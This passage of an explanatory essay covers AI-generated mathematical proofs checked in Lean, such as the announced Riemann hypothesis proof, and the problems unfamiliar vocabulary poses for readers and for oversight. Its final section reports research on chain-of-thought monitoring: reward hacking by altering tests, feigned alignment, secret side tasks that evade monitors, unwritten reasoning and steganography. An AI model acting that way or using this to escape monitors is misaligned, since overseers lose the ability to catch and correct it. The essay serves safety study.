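This protection covers only the Lean file. All three mistakes can remain in the write-up, because Lean doesn't compare the prose with the code. A misleading name in the formal statement causes no error either. Lean would accept a correct theorem about (x − y)² under the name "distance", and a reader could form a false belief about ordinary distances.

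### Does the formal statement match the theorem?

*We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) notes that once the statement is correct, at least in theory, it matters only that a proof exists, not what the proof contains. The statement is therefore the part worth reading. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) warns that a Lean certificate "does not say that the statement means what you think it means".

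Sometimes the mismatch is obvious. OpenAI's October 2026 release has Lean code for 290 theorems, and Xena estimates that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it covers the whole paper.

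Checking is much harder when the statement depends on many new definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions the statement depends on, including the sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

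Buzzard thinks that by far the best evidence for the definitions is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. If one of the sporadic groups had the wrong definition, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and have no proof. This reasoning is fairly convincing for a theorem that gives a complete list, but less so for other theorems, because a faulty definition can also make a theorem too easy to prove. For example, if no object satisfies the definition, then every claim about all such objects is trivially true.

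### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The zeta function has a zero at every negative even number. Mathematicians call these the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the remaining zeros have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

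The release consisted of Lean code. Volunteers counted 175,187 files, about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026). This is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

#### Why there was no paper

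Alpöge announced that a written version ran to over 250,000 pages. In *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a Futurism news story, Landymore (2026) quotes him as saying it would be "obviously inappropriate" to post a "massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'". Three days later, Alpöge called the page count a "joke". Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which would take more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day.

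Alpöge could not write a shorter account because he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Maier wrote on 22 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end.

Landymore complains that the proof is far too long and that Lean code is not a format for human readers. None of these reports attributes the difficulty to odd terminology, and a proof of this size would be unreadable even if every word in it were standard.

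#### How others confirmed it

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next day, endorsed by the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative. It expresses "full confidence" that the proof is correct and goes through four questions that Xena had set out nine days earlier.

1. **Is the statement right?** Alpöge's theorem uses the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
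2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. This can take serious hardware. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imports only mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it. This rules out a file that quietly gives a familiar name a new definition.
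4. **Is the proof valid?** Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Proof checkers can have bugs. Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, to check every proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how people using powerful AI models found a series of bugs in the kernel and other checkers in 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving its theorem, though Breitner, a Lean developer, had never seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to.

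Breitner responded with con-leche, a checker that comes with its own correctness proof. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a proof of a contradiction unless set theory is inconsistent. Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under Breitner's supervision, and the official Lean kernel checked the proof. To guard against bugs in Lean's compiler, Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into the language Rust, producing a second checker called con-ron.

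The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems depend on 1,484,729 declarations and on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. An independent checker accepted all the declarations. The proof therefore contains no undefined terms or extra assumptions, regardless of how much of it people have read.

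Another claimed proof, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. It was written by a person for people to read. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

#### What readers need to check

The statements of Alpöge's theorems take up about twenty lines. In ordinary notation, the one about the zeta function is:

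for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not a negative even number and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The condition s ≠ 1 looks odd because the zeta function has no value at 1, but in Lean a function has a value everywhere. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll built mathlib's zeta function from a formula that involves 1/(1 − s) (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025), and Lean defines 1/0 to be 0. Mathlib's zeta function therefore equals (γ − log 4π)/2 at 1, or about −0.977, where γ is Euler's constant.

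According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that goes through the statements clause by clause, Loeffler's first version left out the condition s ≠ 1. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the artificial value at s = 1 had been 0, then s = 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would have been false regardless of what is true of the actual zeta function. The value isn't 0, so the two versions are equivalent, and Lean can prove this.

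Mathlib borrows the name "riemannZeta" for a function that agrees with the usual Riemann zeta function everywhere except at a single point. The borrowing was harmless in this case, but only people who knew both number theory and Lean could see why that point mattered.

The three statements about Dirichlet L-functions came with the release, so they had not gone through the same vetting in mathlib. Two of them are about zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Some L-functions also have zeros with real part exactly 0, so writing ≤ instead of < in one place would make the statements false.

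Readers also have to know which version of mathlib a proof uses, because a term's meaning can change even when the text stays the same. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a much shorter proof, also written with Claude. Its statements match the originals character for character but refer to definitions in a different version of mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compared the two versions and found that the main definitions were the same but some underlying ones differed. He had not formally checked that the versions were equivalent, though any difference is probably harmless.

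#### From checked code to a readable proof

Sernau's compact edition has about 76,000 lines, so the original was more than 200 times longer than it needed to be. A "readable edition" has about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as many as the compact one, presumably because the shortest version of a proof isn't the easiest to follow.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the argument into three stages. The first proves that certain sums over prime numbers never get too large over long ranges. The second shows that a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would contradict this bound. The third uses the symmetry of the zeta function to rule out nontrivial zeros with real part less than 1/2.

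The guide comes with a glossary, and readers need it. One implication that Lean has checked appears there as "TopG ∧ VWinAt ⇒ RH ∧ Dirichlet GRH", where ∧ means "and". Number theorists will recognise RH and Dirichlet GRH as the Riemann hypothesis and its generalized form, but they won't recognise TopG or VWinAt. Lean could check the implication because the code defines both of these terms.

Other mathematicians have begun to write the argument out in ordinary prose. Rubinstein's working draft, written with the help of three AI systems, reached 265 pages within two days of the release. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a bound on a sum over prime powers and reduces that bound to 13 hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation that also leaves a key arithmetic bound unproved. Both accounts explain how a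 bound on primes leads to the Riemann hypothesis, but readers who want to know why the bound holds still have to read the Lean code.

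## Is this different from human mathematicians who invent their own language?

Human mathematicians also coin terms, and most of their papers are unreadable outside a small specialty. The main difference is what happens to the terms afterward. A human author can usually explain a new term and tends to need it again, and over the years other mathematicians adopt it or drop it. AI systems coin terms much faster than people can try them out, often for a single proof. One advantage of AI systems is that many of their proofs come with formal versions, which the most notorious private language in recent mathematics has never had.

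In the 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston describes how badly specialties communicated long before AI. He writes that most of the audience at an average department-wide talk gets little of value and may be lost within five minutes. At a 1980 workshop, he could explain parts of one proof to topologists in two minutes, but analysts would have needed an hour's lecture first. For other parts, the reverse was true.

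So it matters who finds an AI proof unreadable. It is normal for a combinatorialist to get lost among class field towers. But within a specialty, according to Thurston, people can usually read and understand a 15- or 20-page paper in a few hours or days. That makes it more unusual that the senior mathematician wanted to throw away an AI paper on one of his own favourite problems.

### Coinages that spread

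One of Thurston's examples of a successful coinage is "manifold", a space that looks like ordinary flat space near each of its points. The surface of the Earth is one, because a flat map can show any small region, although no single flat map can show the whole globe without tearing it somewhere. Without the word, an author who wanted to describe the solutions of some equations had to write something like this: no one set of coordinates covers all the solutions, but near each solution there are three coordinates that determine five quantities, and at least one of ten determinants is not zero. (There are ten because there are ten ways to choose three quantities out of five.)

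Thurston claims only that the word "manifold" made insights much easier to communicate, not that it gave experts a new insight. The word spread because authors in several fields were already writing out the long version, and it saved all of them work. It also covered spheres, solution sets and much else, so a theorem about manifolds was useful to people who had never read the paper it came from. A term like "starved", which names a condition inside one argument, has neither advantage.

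In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis gives a more recent example from Garside theory, a small field. He replaced the field's axioms with slightly more general ones and introduced some new definitions in a preprint he never submitted to a journal. One of the definitions then helped him settle a classical problem about groups of reflections, and the new language ended up in a 700-page book. People had a reason to learn it because it had already helped solve a problem they cared about.

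Thurston's career shows how a good mathematician's language can fail. In his first papers, he proved major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He wrote in a formidable style, with cryptic remarks such as that a certain quantity measures the "helical wobble" of a foliation. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field. When Thurston turned to three-dimensional manifolds, he sent out notes that tried to convey how he really thought. The mailing list grew to about 1,200 people, who ran seminars on the notes and told him where they got stuck. Thurston also thinks he had left too few theorems in foliations for other people to get credit for, so explanation wasn't the only difference. But his experience suggests that correct results can drive people out of a subject if the results arrive faster than anyone can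 learn to read them.

AI proofs may introduce too few useful new terms. Bessis quotes Daniel Litt's assessment of the first First Proof test, in February 2026: human authors often develop useful new objects and terminology as they write, "while the models usually just plow ahead". Models have improved a lot since then, but Jenne and colleagues also found few new definitions in later models' answers. Perhaps the main problem is that models label intermediate steps where a person would have looked for a concept, rather than that they name too many things.

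### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

The obvious human comparison is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture. Take two positive whole numbers a and b with no common factor, and let c = a + b. Multiply together the primes that divide a, b or c, using each prime once, and call the result r. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r = 30. The conjecture is that for every ε > 0 there is a constant K such that

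c < K × r^(1 + ε)

for all such a and b. If ε is 0.1, for example, then 30^1.1 is about 42, so K has to be at least 3 to allow for 128. Roughly speaking, if a and b are both divisible by high powers of small primes, their sum usually isn't.

In 2012, Mochizuki posted four papers, totaling about 500 pages, on what he called inter-universal Teichmüller theory. They introduced objects such as "Hodge theaters", "prime-strips" and a "log-theta-lattice". Years later, according to *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023), only a handful of people could understand or verify the proof.

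In the comments on Peter Woit's blog post *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, David Roberts complains that Mochizuki uses "universe" in several conflicting ways. The word has an exact meaning in set theory, but Mochizuki also seems to use it as a loose metaphor. If Roberts is right, the meaning of this borrowed term shifts within the argument, which can invalidate a proof.

In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They reported a gap at Corollary 3.12 that they thought no small modification could repair. James Douglas Boyd, who later interviewed Mochizuki at length, explains the objection in the same comment thread. In Boyd's account, the theory has to treat a certain collection of primes as if it were all the primes, and it keeps the two apart by assigning them to different "universes" with different labels. Scholze and Stix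 simplified the setup and removed the labels, and they immediately got a contradiction.

An example much simpler than the real theory shows how labels could hide a contradiction. Suppose an argument uses two copies of the number line, "left" and "right", and matches each number x on the left with 4x on the right. This is harmless, like converting gallons to quarts. But if a later step treats the two lines as one, so that x on the left is also x on the right, the two steps together give x = 4x, which is false for every number except 0. An author who always writes "left x" and "right 4x" might never notice the contradiction.

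Mochizuki replies that Scholze and Stix simplified away the essential "algorithms". Boyd shares Scholze and Stix's doubts about the proof but hopes that some of the geometry in the papers will be useful on its own. One commenter found Boyd's summary garbled and objected that it made a plain question of correctness look like a philosophical disagreement.

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Hiroki Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians decide that proofs are correct, reports that the journal of Mochizuki's own institute published the papers in 2021. Mochizuki is its chief editor, but a special committee made the decision without him. Fukui adds that the wider community has still not accepted the proof.

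The underlying dispute is mathematical, and better names would not have fixed the proof of Corollary 3.12. But the vocabulary probably made the gap harder to find. Scholze and Stix's report came six years after the papers, although 500 pages of new theory would have taken a long time to read in any vocabulary.

### How AI proofs compare

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who writes as an outsider to mathematics, calls Mochizuki's proof and the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis mirror images. Referees passed Mochizuki's proof but the community didn't accept it, whereas the community certified the Riemann proof within a day, without referees. The table also includes OpenAI's October release, where Xena found that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code.

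| | Mochizuki's abc papers | Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can answer questions | Mochizuki | Claude, and Alpöge, who had not yet mastered the argument | OpenAI's staff, and a model that was not public |
| Formal proof | None | Complete | Partial |
| Text released at once | About 500 pages | 17 million lines of Lean | 722 manuscripts |
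| Later use of the terms | Mochizuki and others still use them | Unclear; a much shorter rewrite appeared within five days | Too early to tell |

#### Asking a model what it meant

A reader who doesn't understand a model's term can ask the model, at any hour and as often as necessary. Questioning a human author doesn't always work. In Mochizuki's case, a week of discussion produced a clear disagreement but no resolution, which is unusual. The commenter who criticised Boyd's summary had pointed out eight to ten serious errors to other mathematicians over ten years, and says they typically needed a couple of days to accept that there was a gap.

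Whether the model can give a useful answer depends on the question. If a reader asks what "the second budget" means, the model can propose a definition, and the reader can substitute it for the term throughout the proof and see whether every step still works. If there is a Lean version, a computer can help with the check. The answer is useful even if the model is guessing, because the reader can test it.

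Questions about why the model chose a term or how it thought of an approach are harder to answer. In a new session, the model usually has the finished text but not the reasoning trace that led to it, so it has to reconstruct an explanation much as any other well-informed reader would. People misremember their reasons too, but Mochizuki in 2018 could draw on years of thinking that never went into his papers.

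Nobody appears to have tested whether the model that wrote a proof can explain its coined terms better than another reader can. One could give the proof to that model and a different one, and ask both to define the terms. If their definitions fit the proof equally well, asking the author is no better than asking any good reader.

Asking models has not settled disputes so far. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Maher Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes an argument over one of OpenAI's ten results from August, a counterexample to a conjecture of Alain Connes. Within a day, a critique claimed that the groups in the construction failed one of the conjecture's conditions. The critique seemed to be machine-generated, and others soon found an apparent error in it. The formal statement includes the condition, with its standard definition, and Lean had checked the proof. Yet the argument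 was still going four weeks later, and some participants had simply asked language models which side was right.

DeMillo and Lipton propose a stricter test. They challenge AI developers to pick one important theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can defend the definitions and answer questions from the audience. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so a company could do this. The speaker would have a reputation to lose, so their answers would carry more weight than a model's answers in a chat. But a company may not yet have anyone who understands the proof well enough to go, as the case of the Riemann hypothesis shows.

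#### What a formal proof changes

A strange term in Mochizuki's papers may hide a false step. A complete Lean proof rules that out, so once somebody has checked that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, readers can trust the theorem before learning the vocabulary.

Timothy Chow points out in the comments on Woit's post that a formal proof of the abc conjecture by Mochizuki's method would end the controversy. Failure to produce one would leave it unresolved, because Mochizuki could blame the people who tried or Lean itself. Only a formal disproof of the conjecture could refute him outright, and Chow doubts that anybody expects one.

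The statement of a theorem can also have a private vocabulary. Kallel and El Louadi counted 218 local definitions, which they call a "private dictionary", in the twelve files that state OpenAI's August results. One file has 60, and another defines its own versions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. Only a specialist who also reads Lean can confirm that these match the standard definitions. OpenAI's records listed the formalization as reviewed by an AI agent.

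#### New words for every proof

Learning somebody's private language is worth the effort only if they keep using it. A vocabulary that takes 100 hours to learn adds five hours of preparation per paper if the author writes 20 papers in it, but all 100 hours go toward a single proof if it is never used again. Mochizuki's readers could at least expect more papers in the same terms. He and four colleagues published explicit estimates in the theory in 2022, and Zhong-Peng Zhou applied it to other equations in 2025, as the references in *From ABC to Effective Roth and Ridout Constants for Cubic Roots* (2026) show.

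AI systems can produce vocabulary on a scale that no person could. Anthropic reports that Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and included 29,500 intermediate theorems, or about 2,700 a day, nearly all of which need a name. An audit, *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), includes a few names from the Riemann hypothesis archive. One file, "TupPinsOfMuIsW", is in a folder labelled with a standard term, "IwasawaDecomposition". Other names include "LinkedTies" and "PlugPt". Nobody will teach these words to students, and most were probably never meant for readers.

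Mathematicians can reuse their terms over a career, but a model can reuse its terms in a later session only if somebody supplies the earlier text or includes it in training. People can still adopt a good concept that a model finds, and the abc conjecture may soon provide an example. On 7 December 2026, Alpöge announced that he had proved it with Claude, along with several other major conjectures. Julien Lausson (2026) reports in *« C'est énorme pour la théorie des nombres »* that Alpöge posted 41 files, none of which contains a proof. *Claude一口气连破8大世纪猜想，横扫数论界* (鹭羽, 2026) reports that Alpöge said they had been searching for a "missing definition" and solved the problems one after another once they found it. His list also includes a proposed definition of "absolute shtukas", which he believes Scholze and his collaborators have also reached. If other number theorists adopt the missing definition,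 it will have succeeded in the same way as "manifold".

### What is a proof for?

How much any of this matters depends on what people want from a proof, and Thurston thought they want human understanding. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with a huge computer calculation. Thurston thought the proof was controversial because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether it was. He also held that mathematical knowledge lives mainly in the minds of a community, supported by written documents, and that mathematics is reliable because people think critically about ideas rather than because they check formal arguments line by line. On this view, a correct proof in impenetrable language serves only a small part of its purpose.

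*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people often forget Thurston was defending his own work at the time. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised him for announcing a grand insight without publishing a full proof. In their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, they answered that Thurston had steered the discussion away from the written record, which is the ultimate goal of a proof, and from honesty about what an author has established. Their reply is stronger now because formal proofs, which Thurston considered "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the time being, are no longer out of reach. Lean can now provide reliability without understanding, so his account of where reliability comes from no longer covers all of mathematics. But a proof checker cannot refute his view of what mathematicians are trying to achieve, because that view is a judgement about value.

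DeMillo and Lipton go further, arguing that an unreadable machine proof doesn't function as a proof at all. They start from their 1979 claim that a theorem becomes knowledge only through its readers. Arguments now take almost no effort to produce, but human attention is a limited common resource. They call the October release "industrial pollution" because a company that releases hundreds of dense manuscripts uses up that resource. Vocabulary is part of their complaint, because mathematicians have to spend days examining a model's definitions before they can begin on its proofs.

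Their prediction that formal verification would never fully certify the proof of a truly interesting theorem failed within the month, when several independent checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Fukui replies that they were right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would take place. People in the Lean community had argued over the definition of the Riemann hypothesis years before anyone proved it, and dozens of volunteers rebuilt the proof when it came out. The community could accept the theorem as true without anyone needing to read the argument.

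The argument about attention is stronger. Kallel and El Louadi express it as a bound. If experts in a field have H hours a month to check what formal statements mean, and each statement takes a hours, they can check at most H/a statements a month. With 100 hours and 20 hours per statement, they can check five, whether ten new results arrive or a thousand. OpenAI reported spending under $2,000 on computing for each of its August problems, so cost is unlikely to limit the number of results. Private definitions therefore use up the time of the few people who can check them, but this doesn't justify the word "pollution", since mathematicians are free to ignore a manuscript.

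In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of the University of Oxford welcomes AI results on the premise that mathematics exists to increase public knowledge and understanding, not to give researchers rewarding work. Juhász argues that nobody would accept cancer researchers turning down a cure because they valued the process of running experiments, so anyone who wants to keep AI away from certain problems should explain how the public would benefit. Juhász also values human study of AI results and expects human and AI-assisted mathematics to coexist.

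The best reply is that a cure works on patients who don't understand it, whereas much of pure mathematics becomes useful only when somebody understands a method well enough to apply it elsewhere. Fukui, who accepts machine-checked proofs without hesitation, calls the unexplained part of such a proof an "understanding debt". Juhász's argument partly allows for this, because it relies on models producing checkable, human-readable proofs whose techniques other people can study. People can barely read an archive full of names like "TupPinsOfMuIsW", even though it can be checked.

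Bessis identifies a practical problem that remains whichever view is right. Mathematicians have always given jobs and prizes for theorems rather than definitions. That worked because solving a famous problem usually required new concepts, so rewarding the theorem also rewarded the concepts. A model can now solve such a problem without finding concepts that anyone else can use. The person who then works out the right definitions and explains the proof has no new theorem to be rewarded for.

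## What does unfamiliar vocabulary mean for people who oversee model reasoning?

Unfamiliar vocabulary makes it harder for an overseer to tell from a reasoning trace what a model is doing. In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm a theorem even if nobody understands the argument. Most work that AI agents do has no such check, and reading their traces is one of the best ways to catch them misbehaving. A more urgent problem, according to recent measurements, is that models can solve harder and harder problems without writing down their reasoning at all.

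### Why safety researchers read traces

An AI agent can misbehave while appearing to do its job. For example, a coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests might alter the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Someone who sees only the finished program may not notice, but models often state such plans in their traces. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about 40 researchers from AI companies, government and universities, gives the examples "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". According to the paper, a trace can also show that a model is only pretending to share its developers' goals, even if it has done nothing harmful yet. It can also show that a test is faulty, or that the model has recognised it as a test.

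Traces can be this revealing because developers usually don't score them directly when training reasoning models. They train the final answer to look helpful and harmless, but this training does little to keep incriminating plans out of the trace.

People can't read all this text, so other models do most of the reading. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, followed by human responders. Probes check the network's internal activity for warning signs, a model reviews what the agent did, and two further stages investigate. A term that would puzzle a person may therefore do little harm if the reviewing model can interpret it correctly.

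Outsiders see much less of a model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI companies let their customers control, reports that OpenAI gives customers summaries in place of raw traces and that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omit the trace by default. A summary may put a model's private terms into ordinary words, so customers can't judge how strange the original was. But Korbak and colleagues worry that if raw traces were published, developers would feel pressure to train them to look respectable, which could make the traces less candid. They don't recommend for or against publishing.

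### Three premises

The argument for relying on traces has three premises:

1. The trace reflects the reasoning behind whatever the overseer wants to catch.
2. The overseer can understand the trace.
3. Training keeps both of these true as models improve.

The first premise rests partly on how language models work. A model processes text through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below. A result from a high layer can reach a low one only if the model writes a token, which the low layers then read. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer can do one step, and a plan needs 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before. The model can do at most 100 steps before it has to write something, so it must write intermediate results at least nine times to finish the plan. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. On easier tasks, models may still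 have a propensity to think out loud, but overseers can't rely on it.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) allows the trace to omit some reasoning, as long as the model can't do dangerous things without thinking them through in text. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most serious harms probably do require difficult reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they regard the question as open.

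Private vocabulary threatens the second premise. Suppose an agent writes, "Take the short route, then report." If "the short route" is its name for skipping a required safety test, the whole plan is in the trace, so the first premise holds. But an overseer who doesn't know the label won't see that the agent plans to skip the test. Korbak and colleagues say most attempts at monitoring would fail in the extreme case, where a model uses words with completely different meanings that nobody can decode. In 2025 they thought this unlikely for the systems of that time, because models learn from human writing and tend to keep using words as people do.

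The third premise is the weakest. Outcome-based training doesn't reward ordinary wording, so a model's vocabulary can drift away from it. Developers could score the reasoning trace to keep it readable, but a model that learns to write acceptable traces may also learn to leave out what its overseers most need to see.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides the argument more finely, into a chain of five conditions with an indicator for each. If several indicators show trouble, it recommends looking for the earliest condition that fails. This is sensible advice for unfamiliar vocabulary, because translating a trace doesn't help if the trace lacks the relevant reasoning.

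### How much do traces help?

In late 2025, researchers at OpenAI built a set of tests for monitorability. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, used three types:

- An intervention test changes the question, for example by adding a hint, and asks whether a monitor can tell that this affected the model's reasoning.
- A process test uses a problem with known solutions and asks whether the monitor can tell how the model reached its answer.
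- An outcome-property test asks whether the monitor can predict some feature of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming test.

Their score, g-mean², multiplies the share of cheating attempts that the monitor flags by the share of honest attempts that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest attempts scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every attempt catches all the cheating but scores 0, because it clears none of the honest attempts.

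OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning is far more effective than monitoring its outputs alone. Its test suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments.

In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the evaluation group METR tested a different setup, where an agent had to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When the agent was GPT-5, access to its reasoning trace raised the share of attempts that monitors caught by over 50 percentage points. Access helped much less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because METR had only summaries of Claude's traces, or because monitors already caught Claude very often without them.

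GPT-5's traces are not always readable, as the "Ear illusions" fragment showed. The GPT-5 result therefore suggests that a trace can contain some unintelligible text and still be very useful to a monitor, perhaps because the evidence the monitor needs is usually elsewhere in the trace.

Neither experiment varied the vocabulary, so neither shows how many more cases monitors would miss if the wording were less familiar. Researchers could measure this by giving monitors two versions of each trace, one in ordinary words and one that replaces those words with undefined labels. Both versions would have the same steps, in the same order and with the same amount of detail, so any difference in detection would come from the vocabulary.

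*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) comes closer to separating the causes. It scores traces on legibility (whether a person can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain all the reasoning needed for the answer). An unexplained term lowers legibility, while a missing step lowers coverage. Leading models scored high on both in 2025. But legibility also depends on order and clarity, so the score doesn't measure vocabulary alone.

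### Three cases that look alike

An overseer who can't follow a trace may be facing any of three problems, each of which calls for a different response. The words may have drifted for no particular reason, the important reasoning may be missing, or the text may have a hidden meaning.

#### Words that drift without purpose

OpenAI's model o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its reasoning. One contributor to the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a LessWrong post, doubts that this was an efficient code, because such a code would be unlikely to repeat a word. The contributor thinks o3's writing slowly changed because nothing encouraged it to stay humanlike. The discussion also compares such writing to private notes, which can be illegible to others without hiding anything.

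Andresen, in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, calls this style "Thinkish" and thinks it is useful. Andresen compares it to Llanito, the mixture of Spanish and English spoken in Gibraltar, whose speakers can always use whichever piece of either language fits best. On this view, the model picks convenient words and outsiders have trouble following. In the experiment where researchers removed illegible passages from models' traces, the models did worse, which fits this view slightly better than the idea that the text is useless.

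Overseers can ask the model what an unfamiliar term means or infer a definition from its other uses, and they can keep a glossary. The main difficulty is staying attentive. If strange phrases are common and nearly always harmless, overseers will learn to skip them, including the rare one that matters.

#### Reasoning that is never written down

A glossary doesn't help if the reasoning isn't in the trace, and there is strong evidence that this is becoming more common. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

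One test rated mathematics problems by the estimated time a strong competition student would need to solve them. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes without writing any working. The best figure for earlier models was about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had looked for the causes. It examined two stand-ins for monitorability, namely how much a model can do without a trace and how well it can control what its trace contains. Models reasoned better without a trace if they had lower perplexity after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity is another way to express surprisal, so lower perplexity means better predictions, which is what developers aim for. Models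 therefore seem to get better at unwritten reasoning as they improve generally. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks all leading companies to publish how the two are related in their own models.

Some design changes have the same effect. A looped model, such as GPT-6 Astra reportedly is, runs text through the same layers several times before it writes a token. With four passes, the 100-layer model in the earlier example could do 400 steps between tokens, and its plan would need to go through the text twice instead of nine times.

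Astra's release set off a public argument about this in September. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to evaluate and report the monitorability of their models. Under a European Union code of practice, developers file this information with the AI Office.

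Overseers who can't rely on the trace have to watch the agent's actions or examine its internal activity, and both are poor substitutes so far. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based partly on interviews with 25 experts, treats monitoring actions alone as a minimum that isn't sufficient, and methods for examining internal activity as promising but immature. In AISI's December tests, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did, though the monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions.

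#### Meaning hidden on purpose

A model could also write text that looks innocent but carries another meaning, which researchers call steganography. For an overseer, concealment counts as "on purpose" if the model's wording consistently hides what it is doing, even if the model has no human kind of intention.

Most of the evidence concerns whether models could hide things, not whether they do. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their reasoning traces, even when told that someone was monitoring them. Larger models had more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and more training after pretraining. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase control. These results partly conflict, perhaps because the effect depends on the kind of training.

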